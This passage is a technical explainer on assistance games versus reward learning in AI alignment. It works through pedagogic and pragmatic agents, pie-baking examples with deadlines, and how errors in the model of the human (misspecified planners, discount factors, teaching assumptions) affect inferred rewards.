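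An *optimal pair* is a pair of policies that maximizes J. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding one also amounts to solving a POMDP, in which the decision-maker is an imaginary coach who sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. Before each step, the coach gives the robot an action and gives Alice a rule covering every goal she might have, such as "fetch apples if you want apple, open the freezer if you want blueberry, and wait if you want cherry". Alice applies the rule to her actual goal, and the coach learns from what she does. For every pair of policies in the game, the coach has a policy that earns the same total reward.

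It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it formed that belief. But the number of rules the coach must choose from can be very large. If Alice has five possible actions, there are 125 rules with three fillings and almost 10 million with ten, which is one reason these policies are hard to compute.

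The optimal pair of policies is the best that Alice and the robot could do if they agreed on everything before Alice learned her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues caution that computing this pair is not the same as solving the game, because a designer can program the robot but not Alice.

Without a coach, the natural goal is an *equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. An optimal pair is always an equilibrium, but a game can have several equilibria, and the players may not settle on the same one. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours works perfectly, and so does reversing them if both players know about the reversal. If the person matches and the robot reverses, the robot brings the wrong object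 every time, which is worse than ignoring the buttons and guessing. Guessing is also an equilibrium, because the person has no reason to press the buttons informatively if the robot ignores them, and the robot has no reason to pay attention if she presses at random.

The optimal pair therefore depends on a convention that somebody has to supply. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who doesn't yet know which option she prefers and uses her choices purely as a code to tell the robot what she has found. The pair can learn as well as possible when they share a code, but mismatched codes can make their performance arbitrarily bad.

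A convention also speeds up learning when a game repeats. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have a target of about 63% of the best achievable reward, and their total shortfall from it after T rounds grows roughly as T^{3/4}. If the players agree beforehand on a code that maps sequences of the person's actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 100 with the code and 1,000 without it.

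### Why Alice should teach

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her can often do better than if she acted like an expert working alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with an example about office supplies. A person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

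An expert working alone makes two of whichever item she prefers, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. The robot's best response to an expert is to make 90 of the item she made two of, or 50 of each if she made one of each.

If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her, and the robot then makes 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00 and the robot adds 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She loses 0.02 on her own work but gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. The expert policy is therefore not her best response to a robot that expects an expert.

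The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, though the loss here is small. Teaching raises the average total over all values of θ from 69.0 to about 69.3.

The gains were far larger in an experiment with simulated people. A person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then starts from a random place and has to collect reward by itself. Reward depends on the distance to either 3 or 10 landmarks, with a random weight on each. The robot learns by an IRL method that assumes a noisily expert demonstrator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert demonstrations with teaching demonstrations, which chose the route τ that maximises

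$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the landmark features along the route, and φ_θ is the sum the robot would expect to see if it knew θ. The first term is the reward earned along the route. The second penalises routes that would mislead the robot, and η sets the balance between the two terms. In one illustrated case, the expert goes straight to the place with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that place is. The teacher also visits another good area.

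Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages from tests of 500 random reward functions with each kind of demonstration. Regret is the reward that the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value.

| | Regret, 3 landmarks | Regret, 10 landmarks | Error in weights, 3 landmarks | Error in weights, 10 landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | 11.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
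| Teaching demonstration | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

The differences were statistically significant on every measure (F > 962, p < 0.0001). With 10 landmarks, teaching cut regret by almost three quarters but barely improved the estimated weights. A robot can act well on a poor estimate of θ if the errors don't affect its choices. Potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged for the same reason.

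The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, an advantage that Alice might lack. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the teacher to be somewhat noisy. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, many different reward functions predict the same route, so the teacher cannot show which one is hers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the robot. A robot that still interprets their actions as expert behaviour would then be using the wrong model of the human.

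### Acting to be understood

In the grid experiment, only the person adapts. A better robot would take into account that she is teaching when it interprets her actions. Fisac and colleagues call such a person *pedagogic* and such a robot *pragmatic*, after the linguistic term for working out what a speaker means from her choice of those words over others.

There is a risk of infinite regress here, since Alice reasons about the robot's belief, the robot reasons about her reasoning, and so on. Fisac and colleagues avoid it by looking for a pair of rules that are consistent with each other. Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, a; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect if she does aᴴ while the robot does a and believes b. She chooses noisily, with k again setting how reliably she picks the better option, and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule on the assumption that she chooses this way:

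$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a; \theta) \propto \exp\big(k\, Q(s, b, a^H, a; \theta)\big), \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The value of the human's action, Q, depends on what the robot will believe afterwards, and what the robot believes depends on how she chooses her actions. A solution is a fixed point, where her choices and the robot's interpretation of them are each right given the other. Fisac and colleagues compute it backwards from the last step of the task. She gets no reward for informing the robot in itself, so she teaches it only to the extent that a better-informed robot earns more reward.

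*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A person and a robot are building with blocks and have stacked two. The person wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person will place one more block, and then the robot will place one.

Suppose the robot assigns A a probability of 0.2, and the person puts her block at the side. A robot that interprets her literally reasons that someone who wants A must do this, while someone who wants B would do it half the time. Its belief in A rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If she wanted A, she could not have prevented this, because putting her block on top would also have led to B. This happens whenever the robot's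 prior belief in A is below one third, even if she never makes a mistake.

A pragmatic robot also considers what the person would have done if she had wanted B. Putting her block on top would have made B certain, while putting it at the side would have left a small chance that the robot would misunderstand and put its own block there too. A careful person who wanted B would therefore have put hers on top, so a block at the side indicates that she wants A. As the person becomes more reliable, the probability the robot assigns to A approaches 1, and it builds the right shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games like this, where the person loses no reward by signalling, one round of such reasoning is enough to reach an optimal pair.

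Fisac and colleagues measured the benefit in a simulated kitchen with four recipes, where the person can't say which one she wants. The table gives the share of meals that were made correctly.

| How reliably the person chooses | Expert person, literal robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| k = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| k = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

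When the person is very noisy, her actions carry little information under either interpretation. At k = 5, the pedagogic pair succeeds more than twice as often. But the comparison changes both players at once, so it doesn't show which change is responsible. Malik and colleagues partly answer this with their own cooking game. When the simulated person taught, she and the robot made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even if her choices were noisy. When she acted as an expert working alone would, with robots trained for the game, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was perfectly rational and about 40% if she wasn't. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the person's teaching.

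The signals can be arbitrary. In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, the person wants soup and the robot expects salad. She does nothing for a turn, and the pragmatic robot infers soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. In the game Malik and colleagues studied, the person does nothing if she wants a sandwich, because soup would have called for tomatoes. Doing nothing is inefficient in that game, and she does it only because the robot will understand. Since a pause means soup in the first example and a sandwich in the second, both players need to work out its meaning in the same way.

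People often coordinate by choosing the most obvious option, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Colour-matched buttons are an example. Lazarski and Fisac suggest that the lone expert's behaviour can also be a focal point, from which both players reason towards the same signals. It is less certain that real people teach robots this way. Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs in a pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary.

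## When the two formulations agree, and what assistance adds

Reward learning is a special case of assistance. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* shows that an assistance problem becomes a reward-learning problem when it is *two-phase*, meaning that the robot finishes learning before it starts acting, and *communicative*, meaning that the person's actions only convey information. Both conditions hold if Alice answers the robot's questions by phone before it starts work in the kitchen, but neither holds if she chops apples beside it while it works.

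### Translating one problem into the other

The equivalence takes the human model as given, so a solution is the assistant's best response to Alice as the model describes her. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, build on Shah's definitions. They call a game communicative if the person's actions don't affect how the state changes and don't depend on what she currently observes. In their version the reward depends only on the state, so giving an answer yields no reward by itself.

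A reward-learning problem consists of a prior over θ, a set of questions, a human model that gives the probability of each answer, a limit of k questions, and a decision problem for the second module. To translate it into an assistance game, we add the questions to the robot's actions, make the answers Alice's actions, and put a counter in the state. Until the counter reaches k, only questions have any effect, and they only produce answers. After that, only the robot's physical actions have any effect, and Alice stays silent.

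The policies in the game are now exactly the reward-learning strategies, each of which specifies what questions to ask and how to act on the answers. Each strategy earns the same expected reward in both problems, apart from a constant factor of γᵏ for the delay, so the best strategy in one problem is also the best in the other.

An assistance problem that meets both conditions can be translated back into reward learning by relabeling the same parts. Before the switch, the robot's actions count as questions and Alice's count as feedback. Since neither has changed the kitchen, the learning phase produces only a belief about θ. Alice conveys nothing more after the switch, so the robot faces an ordinary planning problem with a fixed belief, which is the problem the second module solves in reward learning.

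This relabelling needs both conditions. If Alice could roll out dough while she answered, the robot would have to consider the dough when choosing its questions, which a module that only estimates θ cannot do. If she could still answer after the switch, the best plan would depend on her later answers, but a plan based on a fixed belief cannot take them into account.

Every reward-learning strategy is also an assistance policy, so the best assistance policy has at least as high an expected reward as the best reward-learning strategy. This holds only if the model of the human is correct.

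Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had come close to this result in 2016. They described apprenticeship learning, in which a robot watches a demonstration and later works alone, as an assistance game with a learning phase and a deployment phase. Their example with staples and paperclips is two-phase but not communicative, because the person values the items she makes while teaching.

### Why an average is enough once learning stops

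After the last answer, the robot doesn't need its full belief any more. It can average the reward function over θ and then behave as though that average were Alice's true reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this in a few lines. The value of a policy π when the reward parameters are θ is

$$V^\pi(\theta) = \sum_s w^\pi(s)\, R(s;\theta)$$

where w^π(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. The visits depend on the policy and on how the world works. They don't depend on θ, because the robot learns nothing more about θ that could change its behaviour. The average over the belief b therefore passes straight through the sum:

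$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\big[V^\pi(\theta)\big] = \sum_s w^\pi(s)\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\big[R(s;\theta)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the value of π in an ordinary MDP whose reward is the mean reward. Any standard solver can maximise it.

In the office-supplies game, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. In the deployment phase, its best choice depends only on the mean of its belief about θ. It should make paperclips if the mean is above 5/9, staples if the mean is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. Suppose one robot is sure that θ is 0.5, while another thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both beliefs have a mean of 0.5, so both robots make 50 of each and expect a reward of 50.

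Suppose each robot can first ask one question. The robot that is sure of 0.5 gains nothing, while the other learns which item the person wants, makes 90 of it, and raises its expected reward from 50 to 90. The mean reward is the same in both cases, so a planner that keeps only the mean can't distinguish the case where a question is valuable from the one where it is useless. A robot that can still learn will visit different states depending on what the person wants, so the visits w in the formula depend on θ, and the reward can no longer be replaced by its mean.

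The mean also differs from the best guess. If the second robot's belief is 52% on θ = 1 and 48% on θ = 0, its best guess is that only paperclips matter. If it acts on that guess, it makes 90 paperclips and gets an expected reward of 46.8, less than the 50 it would get from making some of each. Ramachandran and Amir compared their method, which uses the mean, with Ng and Russell's original algorithm, which picks a single reward function. On random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, policies based on the mean lost substantially less reward.

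The reduction also doesn't apply to a robot that guards against the worst case. With 90% of the belief on θ = 1 and 10% on θ = 0, a robot that plans with the mean makes 90 paperclips, for an expected reward of 81. A worst-case planner still makes 50 of each, because paperclips might be worthless. The mean isn't enough for this planner because it doesn't show which values of θ remain possible.

### A pie with a deadline

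The example of Alice's pie shows what a robot can lose by treating its belief as final too early. The numbers are illustrative. The robot has three steps before dinner and can't reach Alice until step 2. Making a crust, asking a question and adding a filling take one step each. The pie Alice wants is worth 10, any other pie 2, and no pie 0. The robot's probability that she wants apple is 0.5, blueberry 0.3 and cherry 0.2. It can make a plain crust, which works with any filling, or a sweet crust, which works only with apple but makes an apple pie worth 11 if she wants apple.

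A reward learner that has to finish learning before step 1 has only its prior. On a plain crust, the mean value is 6 for an apple pie, 4.4 for blueberry, and 3.6 for cherry. An apple pie on a sweet crust has a mean value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.5. The learner therefore makes the sweet crust, which is the right choice if it will never learn more.

The integrated assistant compares plans that include the question. If it makes a plain crust, asks Alice and adds the filling she names, it gets 10 whatever she says. This plan depends on feedback the robot hasn't received yet, and Shah puts the ability to make such plans first.

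| Type of system | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns before step 1, then acts | Sweet crust | Nothing | Apple | 6.5 |
| Waits to learn at step 2, then acts | Nothing | Question | Crust only | 0 |
| Alternates: acts, asks, acts | Sweet crust | Question | Apple | 6.5 |
| Integrated assistant | Plain crust | Question | What she asked for | 10 |

The integrated assistant bakes apple half the time, blueberry 30% of the time and cherry 20% of the time. A robot that baked the same mixture at random would match Alice's wish only 38% of the time and would average about 5. So the whole benefit comes from choosing the pie according to her wish.

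The result holds even if Alice sometimes answers wrongly. If her reply is right 90% of the time, as in earlier versions of the example, the assistant's expected reward is 9.2. The assistant still does better than the sweet crust as long as she is right more than about 56% of the time. But the result does assume that Alice has some idea of what she wants. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a 2017 project that was motivated by how strange this assumption is, since people are often still finding out what they like.

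### Taking turns between learning and acting

"Interactive reward learning" is an obvious attempted repair that keeps the two modules but alternates between them, so that the robot might learn for ten steps, act for ten steps, and then learn again. Shah told TalkRL that he and his co-authors mostly made it up because people kept suggesting that it might work and they wanted to show why it doesn't.

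In the pie example, the only useful order is to act, ask and act again. In step 1, the controller receives the prior and looks for the best plan under it. It plans as if it will learn nothing more, so it compares the same mean values as before and makes the sweet crust. In step 2, the robot asks Alice, who may well say "blueberry". Even then, the robot makes an apple pie in step 3, because it has only an apple crust and an apple pie worth 2 is better than no pie. The expected reward is again 6.5.

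Alternating faster wouldn't help, because the robot already learns between every two actions. The problem is that the controller plans as if each learning phase were the last. For the same reason, it would never take an action just to make a later question possible, such as charging the phone on which Alice will call.

The example depends on the sweet crust. Without that option, the controller plans a plain apple pie, makes the plain crust, learns in step 2 that Alice wants cherry, and adds cherries. It gets the full 10, though it made a flexible crust only by luck. So alternating fails when an early action looks good under the current guess but rules out the alternatives. It can do well when early actions are easy to undo or happen to suit every goal.

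That helps explain why alternating can be sensible in RLHF. Developers who collect new comparisons after each round of training also alternate between learning and acting. But they can discard the policy from an unsuccessful round, whereas the robot no longer has time to make another crust.

### What an open option is worth

Turner and colleagues work out the best behaviour for a robot that is waiting to hear its goal. In their *delayed specification* games, the person stays silent until a random moment and then reveals θ completely. The games are communicative but not two-phase, because the robot acts from the start. They compare the robot to a driver who has no passenger yet and heads for a place where many likely passengers are easy to reach.

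They prove that the best policy before the message trades off two quantities. One is the mean reward collected along the way. The other is how well the robot could do from its position at the moment of the message, averaged over all the goals it might turn out to have. If the person speaks with a fixed probability p at each step, the robot can find this policy by solving an ordinary MDP with the reward

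$$R'(s) = (1-p)\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[R(s;\theta)\big] + p\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[V^*(s;\theta)\big]$$

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. V*(s; θ) is the most reward that a robot could get from state s if it knew θ. When p is 0, only the mean reward remains, and the robot behaves like a reward learner that has finished learning. As p grows, the robot puts more weight on states that would serve many different goals.

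The pie example has a similar trade-off. Suppose Alice may be in a meeting, and answers at step 2 with probability q. The plain crust is worth 10 if she answers and 6 if she doesn't, so its expected value is 6 + 4q. The sweet crust is worth 6.5 either way, so the robot should make the plain crust if q is greater than 1/8. An alternating system chooses as if q were zero, even though it is scheduled to ask her a question.

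Turner and colleagues use their theorem to explain why designers penalise an agent's side effects. In one of their test environments, an agent on the way to its goal can irreversibly push a crate into a corner. The agent's stated goal doesn't include the crate, but the designer's true goal might, so an agent that expects a correction has a reason to keep the crate movable.

The formula also suggests a better repair for the two-module system, which is to have the controller maximise R′ instead of the mean reward. In a delayed specification game, this would be optimal. It would also be much easier to compute than the general case, since solving POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for all of them. But R′ contains p, a forecast of what the person will do later. The repair works because the controller now plans around her future feedback, which makes the system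 an assistance policy even if its code has two modules. The shortcut is also narrow, because it assumes that the robot learns nothing until the person reveals everything, and that the robot's actions don't affect when she does so.

### Questions that can wait

Shah also claims that an assistance policy asks only questions that are relevant to its future actions. His robot that asks about Martians breaks this rule, and a small change to the pie example shows that a robot that chooses questions by information gain can break it too.

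Suppose the robot has made a plain crust, finds no blueberries in the house, and has to choose between two questions. "Is it blueberry?" yields 0.88 bits of information about θ and "Is it cherry?" yields 0.72, so a learner that maximises information gain asks about blueberry. But the robot will bake apple whatever Alice answers, because it can't make a blueberry pie if she says yes, and apple is still the most probable filling if she says no. Asking about cherry raises the expected reward from 6 to 7.6, because the robot can switch to cherry if she says yes.

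A reward learner can make this calculation too, and Shah's robot is a reward learner with a poor rule for choosing questions. A designer can score each question by the expected reward of the best policy after the answer, and some active-learning methods for robots already skip questions that would refine θ without changing behaviour. The equivalence result also supports this, because the best strategy in a two-phase game chooses questions by the reward they lead to. An optimal reward learner therefore wouldn't ask about Martians either.

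A reward learner still can't choose *when* to ask. Suppose a hundred different situations might come up this year, each with a probability of 2%, and knowing Alice's preference would bring a benefit of 4 in any one of them. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1 for trying her patience, none is worth asking in advance, because the expected benefit is only 0.08. So the reward learner asks nothing and guesses when a situation arises. The assistant also asks nothing at the start of the year, but it can ask when a situation arises, for a net gain of 3.9. This will happen about twice a year, so it will ask Alice about two questions.

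### Learning while Alice works

The remaining ability is to infer a person's goal from work she is doing anyway, without asking questions, and to help with that same work. In Shah's example, a robot is putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher when it sees someone collecting the ingredients for a pie, so it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

Here Alice's actions both convey information and change the kitchen, so the problem isn't communicative. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a complete demonstration, often one in which a person operates the robot by remote control, and the robot later does the task alone. Shah points out that a reward learner could watch someone make a whole cake and help with the next one, but it can't help with the cake it is learning from.

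*Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) shows that a helper may need to see very little behaviour to infer another agent's goal. In its experiments, an agent called the prime knows which kind of object to collect, and a helper has to work this out. The prime collects the first object to appear if it is good and stays still if it is bad, in which case the helper infers that the other kind is good. In both cases, the helper then collects the good objects that appear later. A prime working alone took an average of 29.5 actions per episode and earned 5.99 out of an expected maximum of 10. With a helper, it took 4.0 actions, and the average reward rose to 9.29.

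Both agents were artificial and their signals emerged during training, so we can't conclude from the experiment whether a helper would read a person's hesitation correctly. But the helper did learn and help within one short episode, which a system with separate phases for learning and helping couldn't do, however well it interpreted the evidence.

### What reward learning can recover

The gap between the formulations closes if feedback is available before the robot has to start. If the pie robot has a fourth step, a reward learner can wait for Alice, ask her at step 2, and make the crust at step 3. It makes the sweet crust and gets 11 if she wants apple, and otherwise makes the plain crust and gets 10, so it averages 10.5. The integrated assistant can't improve on this, and its best plan is now the same, because it gains nothing by making a crust early when there is time to wait for Alice.

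Retraining between tasks recovers much of the rest if the person's goal stays the same. Suppose the robot bakes ten pies under the original deadline, and Alice tells it after each one what she had wanted. If she always wants the same filling, the reward learner is at a disadvantage only on the first pie. Its expected reward is 6.5 for that pie and 10.5 for each of the other nine, or 101 in total, compared with 104.5 for the assistant. But if Alice picks a new filling each time with the same probabilities, her earlier answers don't help predict her next choice. Retraining then doesn't narrow the gap, and the totals are 65 for the reward learner and 100 for the assistant.

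The case for assistance is therefore strongest for goals specific to the occasion, such as tonight's filling, and weaker for lasting ones, such as a dislike of soggy crusts. Planning around future feedback is the clearest advantage, and it matters when the robot has to begin before it can ask and when early actions are hard to undo. Learning from Alice's own work is also an advantage, but only for help with the task she is already doing. The claim about relevant questions is weaker, because reward learners can choose relevant questions too, although they can't put off a question until they know they need the answer.

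All of these comparisons are between optimal agents. Shah said on TalkRL that the paper evaluates whether the optimal agent for a mathematical formulation is the agent people want, and doesn't cover how to obtain such an agent in practice. He still thinks that AI systems should reason in the way assistance describes, but he didn't plan to work on algorithms that optimise the formulation directly because he thought other work was a better use of his time. Theorists also neglected the practical question for years. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe earlier work as having studied what optimal policies look like without working out how to compute or learn them.

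An imperfect assistance policy may do worse than a good reward learner. If a robot has learned to make the plain crust but not to ask Alice the question, it will put apple in, for an expected reward of 6. The reward learner gets 6.5 by committing to a sweet crust from the start.

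## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

Every comparison so far has assumed that the robot's model of the person is correct. Both formulations need a model, because the robot can learn about θ from a person's actions only if it assumes some relationship between the two. A reward learner uses the model only to turn feedback into a belief about θ, while an assistant also uses it to predict what the person will do next.

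Suppose Alice politely says "apple" whenever the robot asks which filling she wants, to save trouble. Under the robot's human model, though, she names her real choice 90% of the time. If the robot starts with probabilities of 0.5 for apple, 0.3 for blueberry and 0.2 for cherry, her answer raises its belief in apple to 95%, but the true chance is still 50%. A robot in either formulation makes this mistake if it updates on her answer.

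In the version with a deadline, the assistant also plans around Alice's answer. It makes the plain crust to keep its options open and expects a reward of 9.2, but it averages only 6. The reward learner that never asks and commits to the sweet crust averages 6.5. So a wrong human model can hurt an assistant both when it interprets Alice and when it relies on what she will do later. The reward learner's disadvantage is that its error stays in the reward model after training, although developers can at least test that model before they use it.

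### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't fix a wrong human model by learning it from behaviour too, unless we make further assumptions. They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Their argument holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't solve the problem.

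Say Alice picks cherry whenever she has the choice. At least three pairs of planner and reward function explain this perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for cherry | Reward for other fillings | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1 | 0 | Cherry |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | Cherry |
| Takes cherry from habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Cherry |

Asking Alice doesn't establish whether she likes the pie, because her answer is also behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse planner would make her praise a pie she hates. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Watching the person in more environments can't remove this ambiguity, though it can remove some of the ambiguity that remains when the human model is correct.

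The paper also has a more realistic example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only four tens would beat her. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet calling is sensible under both.

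Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. A few more lines of code can turn any sensible pair into a silly one, by running the pair to get the policy and then defining the reward as 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The silly pair is therefore never much more complex than the sensible one. Reversing the sign of the reward and the direction of the planner also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Alice wants from its opposite.

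They also argue that the sensible pair is probably much more complex than the silly ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible pair is more complex is a conjecture, while the earlier steps are proofs that assume a reasonable programming language.

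They propose adding *normative assumptions*, which specify what kinds of reward are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. The noisily expert model is one such assumption, and it excludes the second row of the table by fiat. The result therefore doesn't rule out reward learning or assistance, but developers can't validate a human model just by checking how well it predicts behaviour, because the perverse model predicts equally well.

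Evidence about how a person makes decisions might help. If Alice were a program that estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If the program estimated her chances from Bob's manner and called when they were bad, we would conclude that she wanted Bob. To apply this to a human brain, we would first have to know what its internal signals represent.

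### How much error the model can tolerate

A designer who accepts some human model still needs to know how accurate it must be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for a learner with unlimited data, using two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, while the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

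A model that treats the person as perfectly optimal fails both standards if it is at all wrong. The noisily expert model meets the weaker standard, finding the right best policies, as long as the real person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. It meets the stricter standard only if its sole mistake is in k, the number that sets how reliably the person picks the better option.

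Suppose cherry, apple and blueberry pie are worth 10, 3 and 0 to Alice, and she chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Her mistakes don't follow the noisily expert formula, which with k = 1 gives the pies rewards of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. These rewards rank the pies correctly. But if the robot has to choose between a certain apple pie and a coin flip between cherry and blueberry, it will choose apple, because the expected learned rewards are 1.10 for apple and 0.90 for the coin flip. The expected true rewards are 3 for apple and 5 for the coin flip. If the robot were wrong only about k, all its estimates would be off by the same factor and it would choose correctly.

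None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the world. Potential shaping shows why. In the crust example, a bonus of 4.5 cancelled a penalty of 5 one step later at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89, the penalty is worth only 4.45, which leaves a profit of 0.05. If the shaping were a thousand times larger, the profit would be 50, more than any pie is worth. Alice's own discount factor is 0.9, so she behaves the same with or without the shaping, however large it is. A learner that assumes 0.89 will therefore draw the same conclusion about her reward in both cases, and it can't be close to the truth in both.

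Two later papers by Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how large the error can be. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. It uses a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the discount factor or the world model is even slightly wrong, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, and two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated.

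Skalse and Abate also prove that two people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. If one person very slightly prefers cherry to apple and another very slightly prefers apple to cherry, both will choose nearly at random. They acknowledge that the proof depends on people who are close to indifferent, and that a learner could reasonably exclude such people.

These worst-case results show that bad cases exist, but not how often a real learner would encounter one. Some of the bad cases disappear if the designer can restrict the set of possible rewards. For instance, if only one event ever earns reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policy is best. Skalse and Abate also cite an experimental study in which wrong human models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. That makes it worth building better models, such as ones in which people overvalue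 the immediate future or dislike risk. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the human model from data and found that this had serious practical difficulties.

The discount-factor problem is more serious for an assistant than for RLHF. A rater who picks the better of two finished texts isn't planning over time, so we can interpret her choice without knowing her discount factor. But to interpret Alice's work in the kitchen, the assistant needs to know how she weighs later rewards and what she thinks her actions will lead to. RLHF still depends on knowing what options the person was choosing between, and Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which a wrong guess about the options was sometimes catastrophic.

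### Assuming that people are teaching

Simulated people who teach can make an assistant far more successful, provided that the assistant expects to be taught. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if it expects teaching and doesn't get it. They compare a literal person, who simply pursues her goal, with a pedagogic one, who also teaches. The literal robot is the best response to the first, and the pedagogic robot (the kind that Fisac and colleagues call pragmatic) is the best response to the second. Milli and Dragan prove that the shared payoffs of the four possible pairs always come in this order, apart from ties:

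| Place | Person | Robot | Why the pair does at least as well as the one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teaches | Expects teaching | This robot is the best response to a teacher |
| 2 | Teaches | Takes her literally | By assumption, teaching this robot works at least as well as not teaching it |
| 3 | Doesn't teach | Takes her literally | This robot is the best response to a literal person |
| 4 | Doesn't teach | Expects teaching | |

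It follows that a pedagogic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person.

A designer who wants the best worst case should therefore choose the literal robot. But the ranking doesn't show which mistake loses more compared with having the right model. If nearly everyone taught, the pedagogic robot could still have the higher average payoff.

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people recruited online. Each participant moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. The experimenters paid two cents a point. They told participants in the literal condition that they would earn points only for their own moves, and those in the pedagogic condition that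 they would also earn whatever another person scored after watching their demonstration. Participants in the pedagogic condition tended to visit more of the safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. Each robot then had to guess the reward function from a demonstration.

With simulated people, the pedagogic robot guessed better than the literal robot when the person was teaching, as the theory predicts. With real people, the literal robot was more accurate in both conditions, although its lead among the teachers was not statistically significant. This happened even though the pedagogic robot's model of teaching came from cognitive science, and Ho and colleagues had chosen its settings to match these participants.

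Part of the explanation is that people differ. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people who were supposed to be teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest didn't, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

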